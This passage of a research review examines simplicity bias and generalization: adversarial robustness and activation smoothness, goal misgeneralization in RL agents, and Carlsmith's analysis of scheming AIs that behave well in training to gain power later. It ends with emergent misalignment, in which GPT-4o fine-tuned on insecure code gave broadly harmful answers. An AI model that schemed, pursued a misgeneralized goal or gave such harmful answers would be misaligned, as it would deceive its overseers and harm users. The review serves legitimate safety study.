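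The CIFAR-10 gain came from coarse patterns. On images containing only low frequencies, smoothing raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.1 points. Adding the middle and high frequencies then improved accuracy less than it did without smoothing.

### Fine-tuned models on new data

Chang and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer sets of images from the same ten classes. They also tested the models on nine types of image corruption at medium severity and on several adversarial attacks. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50, then ResNet-101.

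| Test | $\beta = 1$ (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | 96.0 / 96.9 | 96.2 / 97.2 | 96.4 / 97.4 | 96.7 / 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2 / 91.6 | 90.9 / 91.7 | 91.4 / 92.6 | 92.3 / 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 86.0 / 86.9 | 86.0 / 87.0 | 87.7 / 87.6 | 87.2 / 88.7 |
| Corruptions, average | 79.7 / 84.2 | 79.5 / 85.0 | 81.3 / 85.7 | 78.6 / 83.7 |
| PGD attack | 41.2 / 33.9 | 40.7 / 35.5 | 28.1 / 22.4 | 26.6 / 22.7 |
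| One-step gradient attack | 53.9 / 56.0 | 52.3 / 58.4 | 50.1 / 52.2 | 49.3 / 52.7 |
| BIM attack | 88.3 / 90.3 | 86.8 / 91.5 | 87.0 / 87.6 | 86.3 / 86.4 |
| Pixle attack | 15.6 / 17.9 | 17.8 / 15.2 | 12.8 / 18.1 | 3.6 / 12.2 |

Smoother models did better on both newer collections, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, but they also did better on ordinary test images. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.7 in ResNet-50 cut ordinary errors by about a sixth, errors on CIFAR-10.1 by about a fifth, and errors on CIFAR-10.2 by only a twelfth. Most of its gain after the shift is therefore about what we would expect from its better ordinary accuracy. ResNet-101 gives slightly better evidence of a separate benefit, because its ordinary errors fell by only 5% while its errors on the newer collections fell by 8% and 14%. In the transformer, lowering the LayerNorm factor from 1 to 0.9 raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.7%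 on CIFAR-10.1 and by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10.2.

The results are much less clear on iWildCam, a dataset of wild animal photographs taken by automatic cameras. The shifted test uses photographs from cameras not used in training. The score is macro-F1, which weights rare and common species equally.

| Model | Setting | Cameras seen in training | New cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | $\beta = 1$ | 42.5 | 27.4 |
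| ResNet-50 | $\beta = 0.9$ | 46.2 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-50 | $\beta = 0.8$ | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| ResNet-101 | $\beta = 1$ | 44.4 | 27.5 |
| ResNet-101 | $\beta = 0.9$ | 48.0 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-101 | $\beta = 0.8$ | 47.5 | 27.8 |
| Transformer | factor 1.2 | 45.3 | 26.6 |
| Transformer | factor 1.1 | 46.9 | 26.6 |
| Transformer | factor 1.0 | 45.8 | 24.7 |
| Transformer | factor 0.9 | 44.3 | 26.6 |

Chang and colleagues conclude from the average of the scores on familiar and new cameras that a stronger simplicity bias helps the ResNets here and that the transformer needs a weaker one. But ResNet-50's best average comes entirely from familiar cameras, since its score on new cameras fell slightly. The transformer scored about 2 points higher on new cameras whether they made it simpler or more complex. That looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of simplicity, though the tables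 give no error ranges to help distinguish the two.

On corrupted images, moderate smoothing worked best and further smoothing lowered accuracy. Shot noise, a type of grain, accounts for much of the drop. ResNet-50's accuracy on it fell from 38.6% with ReLU to 26.2% at $\beta = 0.7$, while its accuracy on blurred images rose from 92.3% to 93.9%. The fall is odd, because a network that responds less to fine detail should be less affected by grain. Chang and colleagues suggest that the corruptions cover a wider range of frequencies than clean images do, but this doesn't quite explain the fall.

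### Whether the attacks worked

In the attack results, however, greater complexity seems to go with greater robustness. As ResNet-50 became smoother, its accuracy under PGD fell from 41.2% to 26.6%, and as the transformer became more complex, its accuracy rose from 17.3% to 32.5%. Chang and colleagues connect this with Mądry and colleagues' argument that robust classification needs a more complex boundary. But that argument is about networks trained to resist attacks, and none of these models were trained that way.

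A more basic problem is that BIM missed much more damaging changes within the permitted limit of 0.03 per pixel, which is slightly less than the usual 8 out of 255. BIM repeats the one-step attack in smaller steps, so it should do at least as much damage, but it left the ReLU version of ResNet-50 with 88% accuracy, while the one-step attack left 54%. Even attack images made for ResNet-101 cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 56%. PGD cut it to 41%, but a good attack of this size usually leaves ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with almost no accuracy.

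Smoothing might then have reduced gradient obfuscation, the jaggedness that keeps weak attacks from finding adversarial examples. The attacks would succeed more often even though the models were no less robust. Chang and colleagues didn't test this inference, but running AutoAttack on all the models would be a good check.

The Pixle attack, which rearranges pixels without using gradients, gives mixed evidence. ResNet-50's accuracy under Pixle collapsed at $\beta = 0.7$, which suggests that gradients aren't the whole explanation. But ResNet-101 had its best result at $\beta = 0.8$, and the transformer's accuracy stayed between 90.6% and 92.6% with no trend. Pixle's changes to the image also aren't small, so it measures a different kind of robustness.

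Hu and Balestriero found that the same activation function had the opposite effect when it replaced ReLU in trained networks, with no further training. Under an attack of 8/255 per pixel, an ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.3% to 9.3%, and a ResNet-152's from 0.3% to 13.5%. They searched for the best $\beta$ on the test images, in steps of 0.01 from 0.5 upwards, so the search would also have picked any value at which the attack happened to fail. Here too, the attack may have been too weak, because their unmodified CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 kept 55% accuracy under changes of length 0.5, whereas changes of that length altered the predicted class of all 100 images in Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network.

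The same replacement did almost nothing for corrupted images, with a gain of at most 0.2 points in nine comparisons. Hu and Balestriero also report better "out-of-distribution transfer" to new datasets, but they trained a new output layer on each one. Their result therefore shows that the smoothed network's features are useful for new tasks, but doesn't show whether a fixed classifier stays accurate on data from a new source.

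Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the maximum curvature of an activation function more systematically in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They found that too little curvature limits what the network can represent, while too much leads to sharper minima and worse robustness on new images. If so, robustness could improve with smoothness over part of the range and with complexity over another part.

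Chang and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, in which an attacker designs altered images on one network and uses them on another. They varied the smoothness of the attacker's network and left the target unchanged. When the attacker used ResNet-50, smoothing it from $\beta = 1$ to 0.7 lowered the accuracy of the target, ResNet-101, from 55.3% to 53.5% under PGD. With the networks' roles reversed, the target's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 52.8%. These experiments show only that simpler models produce slightly stronger transferred attacks, although the paper describes simpler models as more robust to such attacks.

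### Activation functions learned for each task

Teney and colleagues let an algorithm find the activation function instead of choosing a family of functions beforehand. They represented the function by about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a new network on part of the data while the activation function stayed fixed. An outer loop then measured the loss on other data and moved the points to reduce it. The cycle repeated with new random weights and a new split of the data, so the function couldn't become specialized to one network. They then trained fully connected networks with the finished function in the ordinary way.

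For image classification, the search yielded little improvement. Starting from ReLU, it produced a smooth curve much like GELU, which is already widely used. Starting from a flat line at zero, it produced a wave-like function that worked about as well, so ReLU-like functions are good for these datasets but aren't the only good ones.

The results differed when the networks had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. Class numbers don't follow visual similarity, so the correct output often jumps between similar images. The learned function raised accuracy from 42.9% to 54.1% on SVHN and from 16.1% to 22.6% on CIFAR-10. Networks that were more complex, as measured by total variation, were also more accurate on this task, but not in classification.

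Complexity also helped on many of 16 tabular datasets, whose columns hold values such as dates and prices. ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but learned activation functions closed the gap. The best version learned a separate function for each column and produced sharp boundaries parallel to the axes, as decision trees do. The best level of complexity varied a lot between datasets, and the simplest networks did well on some.

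In arithmetic tasks such as adding two numbers modulo 27, a network often fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. Learned activation functions made networks generalize about ten times sooner on modular addition. A single function learned across 22 such tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. The function learned for modular addition looked like a sine wave. This function has high total variation, but because modular addition repeats, a network built from waves can represent the task compactly. Whether the better network is simpler or more complex again depends on how one describes it.

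These gains are on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Only Teney and colleagues' experiment on shortcuts involves a shift. Like Shah and colleagues, they joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs so that either half predicted the label, but they used all ten classes of each. In one test set, the digit still predicted the label but the photograph was random. In another, the photograph predicted the label and the digit was random. They learned one activation function using validation images in which only the digit predicted the label, and another using images in which only the photograph did.

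A ReLU network with 32 hidden units relied on the digit, and its accuracy was 10%, the chance level, when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned for photographs made the network rely more on the photograph, and one learned for digits made it rely more on the digit. The difference between the two was clearer when Teney and colleagues also limited the size of each layer's weights. The architecture can therefore influence which feature a network uses, even if the training data are identical.

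The remedy was only partial. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous CIFAR-10 images, and with enough further training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit. The two learned functions also differed less clearly when street numbers from SVHN replaced the photographs. Most importantly, the method needs validation data in which the shortcut already fails. The outer loop directly rewarded use of the photograph, so the experiment doesn't show that making a network more complex is enough to make it use the reliable feature. Teney and colleagues don't claim to have a method for handling distribution shifts.

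### Limits on sensitivity

Another way to make a model simpler is to limit how fast its outputs can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if a change of length $r$ in the input never changes the output by more than $Lr$. If a classifier's leading score is ahead by $g$ and this lead has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

$$\text{margin} \ge \frac{g}{L}$$

A lead of 2 and a constant of 4 guarantee a margin of at least 0.5. The exact constant of a deep network is too hard to compute, so researchers use upper bounds.

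*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two fully connected networks that classify about 45% of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. As an attack grew stronger, accuracy fell more gradually in the network with the lower bound. The networks were also trained with different optimizers, so the limit on sensitivity may not be the only cause. A bound 500 times lower doesn't mean the network is 500 times less sensitive, because either bound may be far above the true value.

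*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports that a constrained network stayed the most accurate under "distributional shift", but the shift was random noise added to MNIST digits. This tests robustness to corruption, and limiting the network's sensitivity should help with that for much the same reason it helps against adversarial attacks.

Such limits can greatly reduce accuracy. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a penalty that applies when a small change to an image moves the network's internal representation too far. Making the penalty 100 times heavier lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 0.4 points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette. Any benefit at a new hospital would first have to make up for losses like these.

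None of these three experiments involves a natural shift, and the margin guarantee doesn't extend to one.

### Adversarial training and natural shifts

Adversarial training also makes a network less sensitive to small changes. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) tested it directly on natural shifts. They trained networks on recordings that each focus on one bird, then tested them on soundscapes, in which unattended microphones pick up several species at once along with wind and other noise. They measured performance by mean average precision over species, where 1 is perfect.

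| Test set | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PER | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| NES | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| UHH | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| HSN | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| NBP | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SSW | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| SNE | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

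(ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, and AudioProtoPNet adds a layer that compares each sound with learned examples.)

Adversarial training improved the score in 11 of the 14 comparisons and lowered it by 0.01 in one. Heinrich and colleagues chose the attack strength on a separate dataset, so they didn't tune it to these results. They also estimated the size of each shift and found that gains tended to be larger when the shift was larger. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the training method in the table and 0.75 for a variant that attacks the network's internal representation. With only seven datasets, neither correlation would be statistically significant by the usual test.

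It's less clear that resistance to attack caused the improvement. The adversarially trained networks still lost over 99% of their performance under a direct attack half as strong as the one used in training. The method also perturbed the network's weights during training, which tends to produce flatter solutions in weight space. The altered recordings may have helped mainly by adding variety to the training data.

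Theory suggests that adversarial training can also make a model less robust to distribution shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) builds on a 2022 study in which Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. With a limit on the largest change to any one input coordinate, this increase occurred when the spurious feature had the larger scale.

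Suppose a linear classifier gets one number for the bird and one for the background. Each number is a fixed signal, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In 5% of the training examples, the background signal has the wrong sign. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.3 can reduce a signal of 1 by 30%, but a signal of 2 by only 15%. Training on the shifted examples therefore makes the classifier rely more on the stronger signal.

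Wang and colleagues use a simplified procedure that allows an exact calculation. They find the best linear classifier for the original data, use it to perturb the data, and then find the best classifier for the perturbed data. The table shows the results for the example, with accuracy measured on unperturbed test data in which the background matches the bird half the time.

| Bird signal | Background signal | Original training data | Perturbed training data |
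| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 63% | 54% |
| 2 | 1 | 96.4% | 96.8% |

The perturbation makes the classifier depend even more on the background when the background is the clearer signal, and a little less when the bird is clearer.

How strongly the background correlates with the label also matters. Wang and colleagues found that when this spurious correlation is moderate, perturbations with a limit on each input's change improve accuracy after the shift over a broad range of signal strengths, while perturbations with a limit on total length show no such consistent benefit. A likely reason is that an attacker limited only on each input shifts every feature by the full amount, including a background feature that the classifier barely uses, which can cancel a weak correlation. With a limit on total length, the attacker puts most of the change into features the classifier already relies on.

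Simulations with ordinary adversarial training, using a linear classifier on artificial data with two features, gave the same pattern. Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to measure how clear each signal is in real data, so a hospital can't yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training would make its tumour classifier rely more on cell shape or on the tint of the slide.

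## Which goal a trained agent pursues in new situations

A tumour classifier that relies on slide tint mislabels slides from a new hospital. An agent can fail in a worse way, by skilfully doing something nobody wanted.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward, and the only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places after training, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

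Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck has instead lost its competence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot smoothly around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, scoring worse than if it had done nothing.

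A "goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues require only that the agent acts as if it were solving some task, and that it could do the intended task with a little tuning. Several descriptions can fit the same agent. In CoinRun, "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" all earned the same reward in training. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor kept going right and passed through it all 114 times.

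### Two goals with the same reward

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state this problem formally. Let $U$ be the training objective and $\tilde U$ some other goal. Training is ambiguous between them if the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are best for both in every training distribution $\sigma$:

$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[\tilde U]$$

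Friedl and colleagues consider a training method that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. They prove that if, in some other situation, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly on $U$, then the method may produce an agent that pursues $\tilde U$.

Their example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

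The proof shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not that it is likely. It also doesn't rule out a training method that avoids the wrong goal by favouring some of the equally successful agents over others.

An agent may learn the wrong goal even if the intended goal scores slightly higher in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 1,000 and the maximum reward per maze is 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 per maze on average. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average reward could produce this mouse.

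Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the mazes. The adversary looks for mazes with high regret, meaning a large gap between the reward the mouse gets and the reward the best policy would get. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese far from the corner, where the mouse's loss is no longer negligible. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is nearly as low as possible can't misgeneralize in this way. Existing training methods based on regret did better than ordinary training, though they still failed in some cases. The approach requires developers to build situations that separate the two goals and to reward the right behaviour in them. Where they can, a few such situations may help a lot. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

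### What makes a goal simple

When two goals lead to the same behavior in every training situation, the learner's prior determines which one the agent learns. The essay *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that it learns the simpler one. In its example, "go to the end of the level" probably needs fewer parameters than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". More weight settings would then produce the simpler goal, so training would be more likely to find one of them, as in the volume argument for simple functions in general.

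This is plausible, but it doesn't explain CoinRun very well. The intended goal, "go to the coin", is as short in English as "go to the end", and one would have to know which is simpler for the network. Langosco and colleagues also mention that an agent might learn the wrong goal because that goal may offer more frequent feedback. They trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Collecting keys is perhaps a simpler goal than opening chests, but the agent could also make progress on it more often in training.

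The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, examines what "simple" could mean for a goal. He is interested in schemers, models that behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. One argument for expecting them is that a great many goals could motivate scheming, so training can choose the simplest of them. Carlsmith distinguishes three meanings of the word:

- A goal can be simple because a short computer program could express it. The length then depends on the programming language.
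- It can be simple because the network needs few parameters to encode it. Carlsmith prefers this meaning, because training has to work with a limited supply of parameters.
- It can be "simple" merely in the sense of being more probable beforehand. The claim that training favours simple goals is then true by definition and predicts nothing.

Even under the second meaning, a goal's simplicity depends on what the network already represents. A capable model needs a concept of honesty to understand people, whatever its own goals are. Making honesty its goal therefore only requires connecting that existing concept to the part of the network that drives behaviour. Carlsmith imagines a network with $2^{50}$ concepts, any of which could become a goal and could be identified with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a typical goal would take at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the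 simplest one, or one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion parameters. He calls this an intuition pump, and concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models but that the difference may be very small.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training favours simplicity. If simple goals help by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 parameters hardly matter. But some theories of simplicity bias imply that each extra bit of description roughly halves a function's prior probability, which would make a 50-bit difference decisive. Carlsmith doesn't assume such a prior, and he suspects that one theorem often cited for it is nearly vacuous.

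In the strong version of the hypothesis, training selects the simplest long-term goal regardless of what it rewarded along the way. Carlsmith also points out that a model trained to collect gold coins might then end up trying to maximize hydrogen, and he is sceptical of such predictions. One could reply that whatever is prominent in training becomes simple for the network to pursue, but that would make the intended goal simpler too.

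### From the corner to the cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) observed agents moving from simple policies to more complex ones. They used a version of the cheese task without inner walls, on an 11 by 11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and in a random cell in the rest.

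The agents typically went through three phases, with fairly sudden changes between them. At first they moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then they headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. They went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. If training had stopped in the middle phase, a designer who wanted the agent to find cheese would have got one that mostly went to the corner.

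Elliott and colleagues measured each policy's complexity with the local learning coefficient. This coefficient describes how quickly the volume of weight settings that meet a performance requirement shrinks as the requirement approaches the trained network's performance. A low value means that many nearby settings do almost as well. Over 25 training runs, the coefficient averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

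Their theory explains the order through a trade-off. For an idealized learner that has seen $n$ episodes, each candidate policy has a cost of about

$$n G + \lambda \log n$$

where $G$ is its regret per episode and $\lambda$ its complexity. The learner prefers the policy with the lower cost. If a simpler policy has complexity lower by $\Delta\lambda$ but regret higher by $\Delta G$, it stays ahead as long as

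$$\Delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\Delta G$$

The measured complexities of the last two phases differ by about 203. If going to the corner reduced reward by 0.1 per episode (an invented figure), the learner would switch to the cheese after about 20,000 episodes. Marty and colleagues found a similar trade-off for shortcuts in classifiers, where a simple rule has the advantage at first but its errors add up.

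The theorem applies to the idealized learner, and nobody has proved that gradient descent behaves the same way. The experiments support the predicted order, but they don't separate simplicity from frequency, because the corner was also by far the most common place for the cheese. Elliott and colleagues note that if the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, agents have no incentive to learn the corner policies. The coefficient measures complexity in weight space, and it fell gradually during the last phase even though the agents' behaviour barely changed.

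Shah and colleagues saw a similar progression in an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The agent first learned to chop whatever it could and wiped out nearly all the trees. Much later, it learned to leave most of them standing when they were scarce. Chopping everything is the simpler policy, but Shah and colleagues say the agent learned it first because it had until then been so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward.

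### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. A simplicity argument can account for this, since a network can read colour from individual pixels but has to combine many pixels to work out shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a smaller version of the maze and found a different explanation. The network receives each image as grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one.

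Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The training runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line while others still chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek infer that the agents that chose the green line had learned to detect yellow through the green channel of the image, and had not learned to seek lines.

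With plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. So the grid an agent used explains much, but not all, of its apparent preference between colour and shape. A few agents behaved unlike almost all the others. For example, in a separate group of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

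The goals these agents learned depended on how the image was encoded and, for a given encoding, on chance. They didn't learn "go to yellow things", even though that is a short description in English.

### 298 agents in mazes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young took a more systematic approach. They trained agents with many different histories, recorded what each one pursued in new mazes, and tried to predict these choices from the training history alone.

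Each maze was a grid of 8 by 8 cells containing one goal object. The object was black, red or blue, and was a cross, a diamond, a plus or a ring, which gives 12 possible goals. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained 8 copies of each agent on a second goal, one for each of the 8 red and black objects, which gave another 96 agents. They trained 190 more with histories that included a distractor, a second object that earned nothing.

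For the tests, Brown and Young added a colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that no goal had during training. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each of the 298 agents played 100 episodes with every pair, and they counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it ran out of time.

These choices were largely consistent with each other, though nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent will choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. With near-ties excluded, the scores identified the preferred object 89.73% of the time.

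Shape usually mattered more than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, although one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

Agents trained in two stages kept their preferences from the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it pursued crosses as well. If the two goals shared a feature, the earlier training also blocked new learning. Agents trained on a red diamond and then a red cross became more attracted to red, but they valued crosses much less than agents trained on the red cross alone. The order of the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but it had no strong effect when they had nothing in common.

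The preference for shape is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. The two studies used different networks, objects and colours, and yellow appeared in two of the three grids, while red, blue and green each appeared in one. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each history, though they argue that the many related histories partly make up for this. That seems fair for the average patterns, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason not to rely much on any individual agent.

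### Predicting a choice from training history

Brown and Young's model replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, written $w$, and simulates how training changes those numbers. Suppose an agent has learned to reach a red cross and now has to choose between a red ring and a blue cross.

The model first gives each object a value. An object is a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value is

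$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $S$ is a table of fitted numbers that is the same for all agents. It records how strongly each feature affects learning and how far training on one feature carries over to another. Before training, all ten numbers in $w$ are −0.372, which gives the red cross a value of −1.38.

Next, the model simulates training by adjusting $w$ to make reaching the goal more likely, with a bonus for keeping some randomness in the choice. The bonus has a fitted strength $\tau$ of 0.698, and the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, or 1.43. By then, the red cross has gained 2.82.

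Other objects gain in proportion to their similarity to the goal $\phi_g$:

$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{\phi \cdot SS^\top \phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^\top \phi_g}$$

For the blue cross, the share is 7.87 / 12.57, or 63%. For the red ring, it is 3.10 / 12.57, or 25%. The blue cross has the larger share because the fitted strength of "cross" is 8.9, about twice the 4.5 for "red".

| Object | Value before training | Gain | Value after training |
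| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | −1.38 | 2.82 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | −1.19 | 1.76 | 0.57 |
| Red ring | −2.03 | 0.69 | −1.34 |

Finally, the model turns the values into probabilities. Reaching neither object has a value of 0, so

$$P(\text{blue cross}) = \frac{e^{0.57}}{e^{0.57} + e^{-1.34} + 1} = 0.58$$

The red ring gets 9%, and the remaining 33% is for running out of time.

Suppose the same agent had first learned to reach a red diamond. That training would already have raised the red cross from −1.38 to −0.04, so the second stage would have to add only about half as much as before. The blue cross would end at −0.79 and the red ring at −0.16. The model predicts that this agent reaches the red ring in 37% of episodes and the blue cross in 20%, so training on the earlier goal reverses the preference. In the model, this explains the blocking that Brown and Young observed. The model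 also explains persistence, because the second stage changes $w$ only in the direction of the new goal and leaves the rest of the first stage's changes in place.

### How good the predictions are

Brown and Young scored the model with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed frequencies, which is 0 when they match exactly and grows as they differ. They compared the model with three simpler versions. One ignored the order of the stages, one allowed no carry-over between features, and one used only the last stage of training. The table gives the average score on histories the models had not been fitted to, where lower is better.

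| Model | Random quarter of histories held out | Fitted on one stage, tested on two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No carry-over between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full model's error is less than half that of a uniform guess, even when it is fitted only to one-stage histories and tested on two-stage ones. When it is fitted to all the data, its error is 0.151. No model that adds separate values for colour and shape could get below 0.125 on those data, so the full model captures most of the predictable variation. It picks the object that the agent reached more often in 88% of clear cases, or 79% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

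Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse. In the first column, ignoring the order of the stages makes a difference smaller than the margin of error. Order matters more in the second column. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the overall variation, and that their model may not capture them fully.

None of this work measured a decision boundary. The agents' networks do have boundaries, which divide possible maze images into regions where the agent moves up, down, left or right. But an agent that looks for red things and one that looks for crosses would make the same moves in every maze whose only object is a red cross. Their boundaries could therefore be equally smooth around the training images, in which case smoothness would not reveal which goal an agent had learned.

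Simplicity in a broader sense didn't predict the goals either, at least not in any obvious way. Colour is easier to read off the pixels than shape, but the agents usually chose by shape. The objects each agent had trained on, together with the strengths of their features, did predict the goals. Brown and Young fitted these strengths to the behaviour of hundreds of agents with the same architecture. They attribute the advantage of shape to convolutional networks in particular, so other kinds of network would probably need new measurements.

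## Why language models generalize from narrow fine-tuning

Brown and Young could predict their agents' choices because they knew each agent's whole training history. A large language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before anyone fine-tunes it for a particular job, and what it learned can determine how far the effects of a little fine-tuning spread.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time on new requests, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The original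 GPT-4o gave no such answers, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Its rate depends a lot on the questions asked. The rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance it was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

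Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had asked for, say for a computer security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result. Owain Evans, who helped discover it, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knew of no theory that would have predicted it.

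Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful answers are scattered and don't serve any one goal. But both raise the question of why a model learns one generalization rather than another. "Write insecure code" and "be harmful in general" fit the training data about equally well, so something other than the data has to favour one of them.

### Forcing a model to stay narrow

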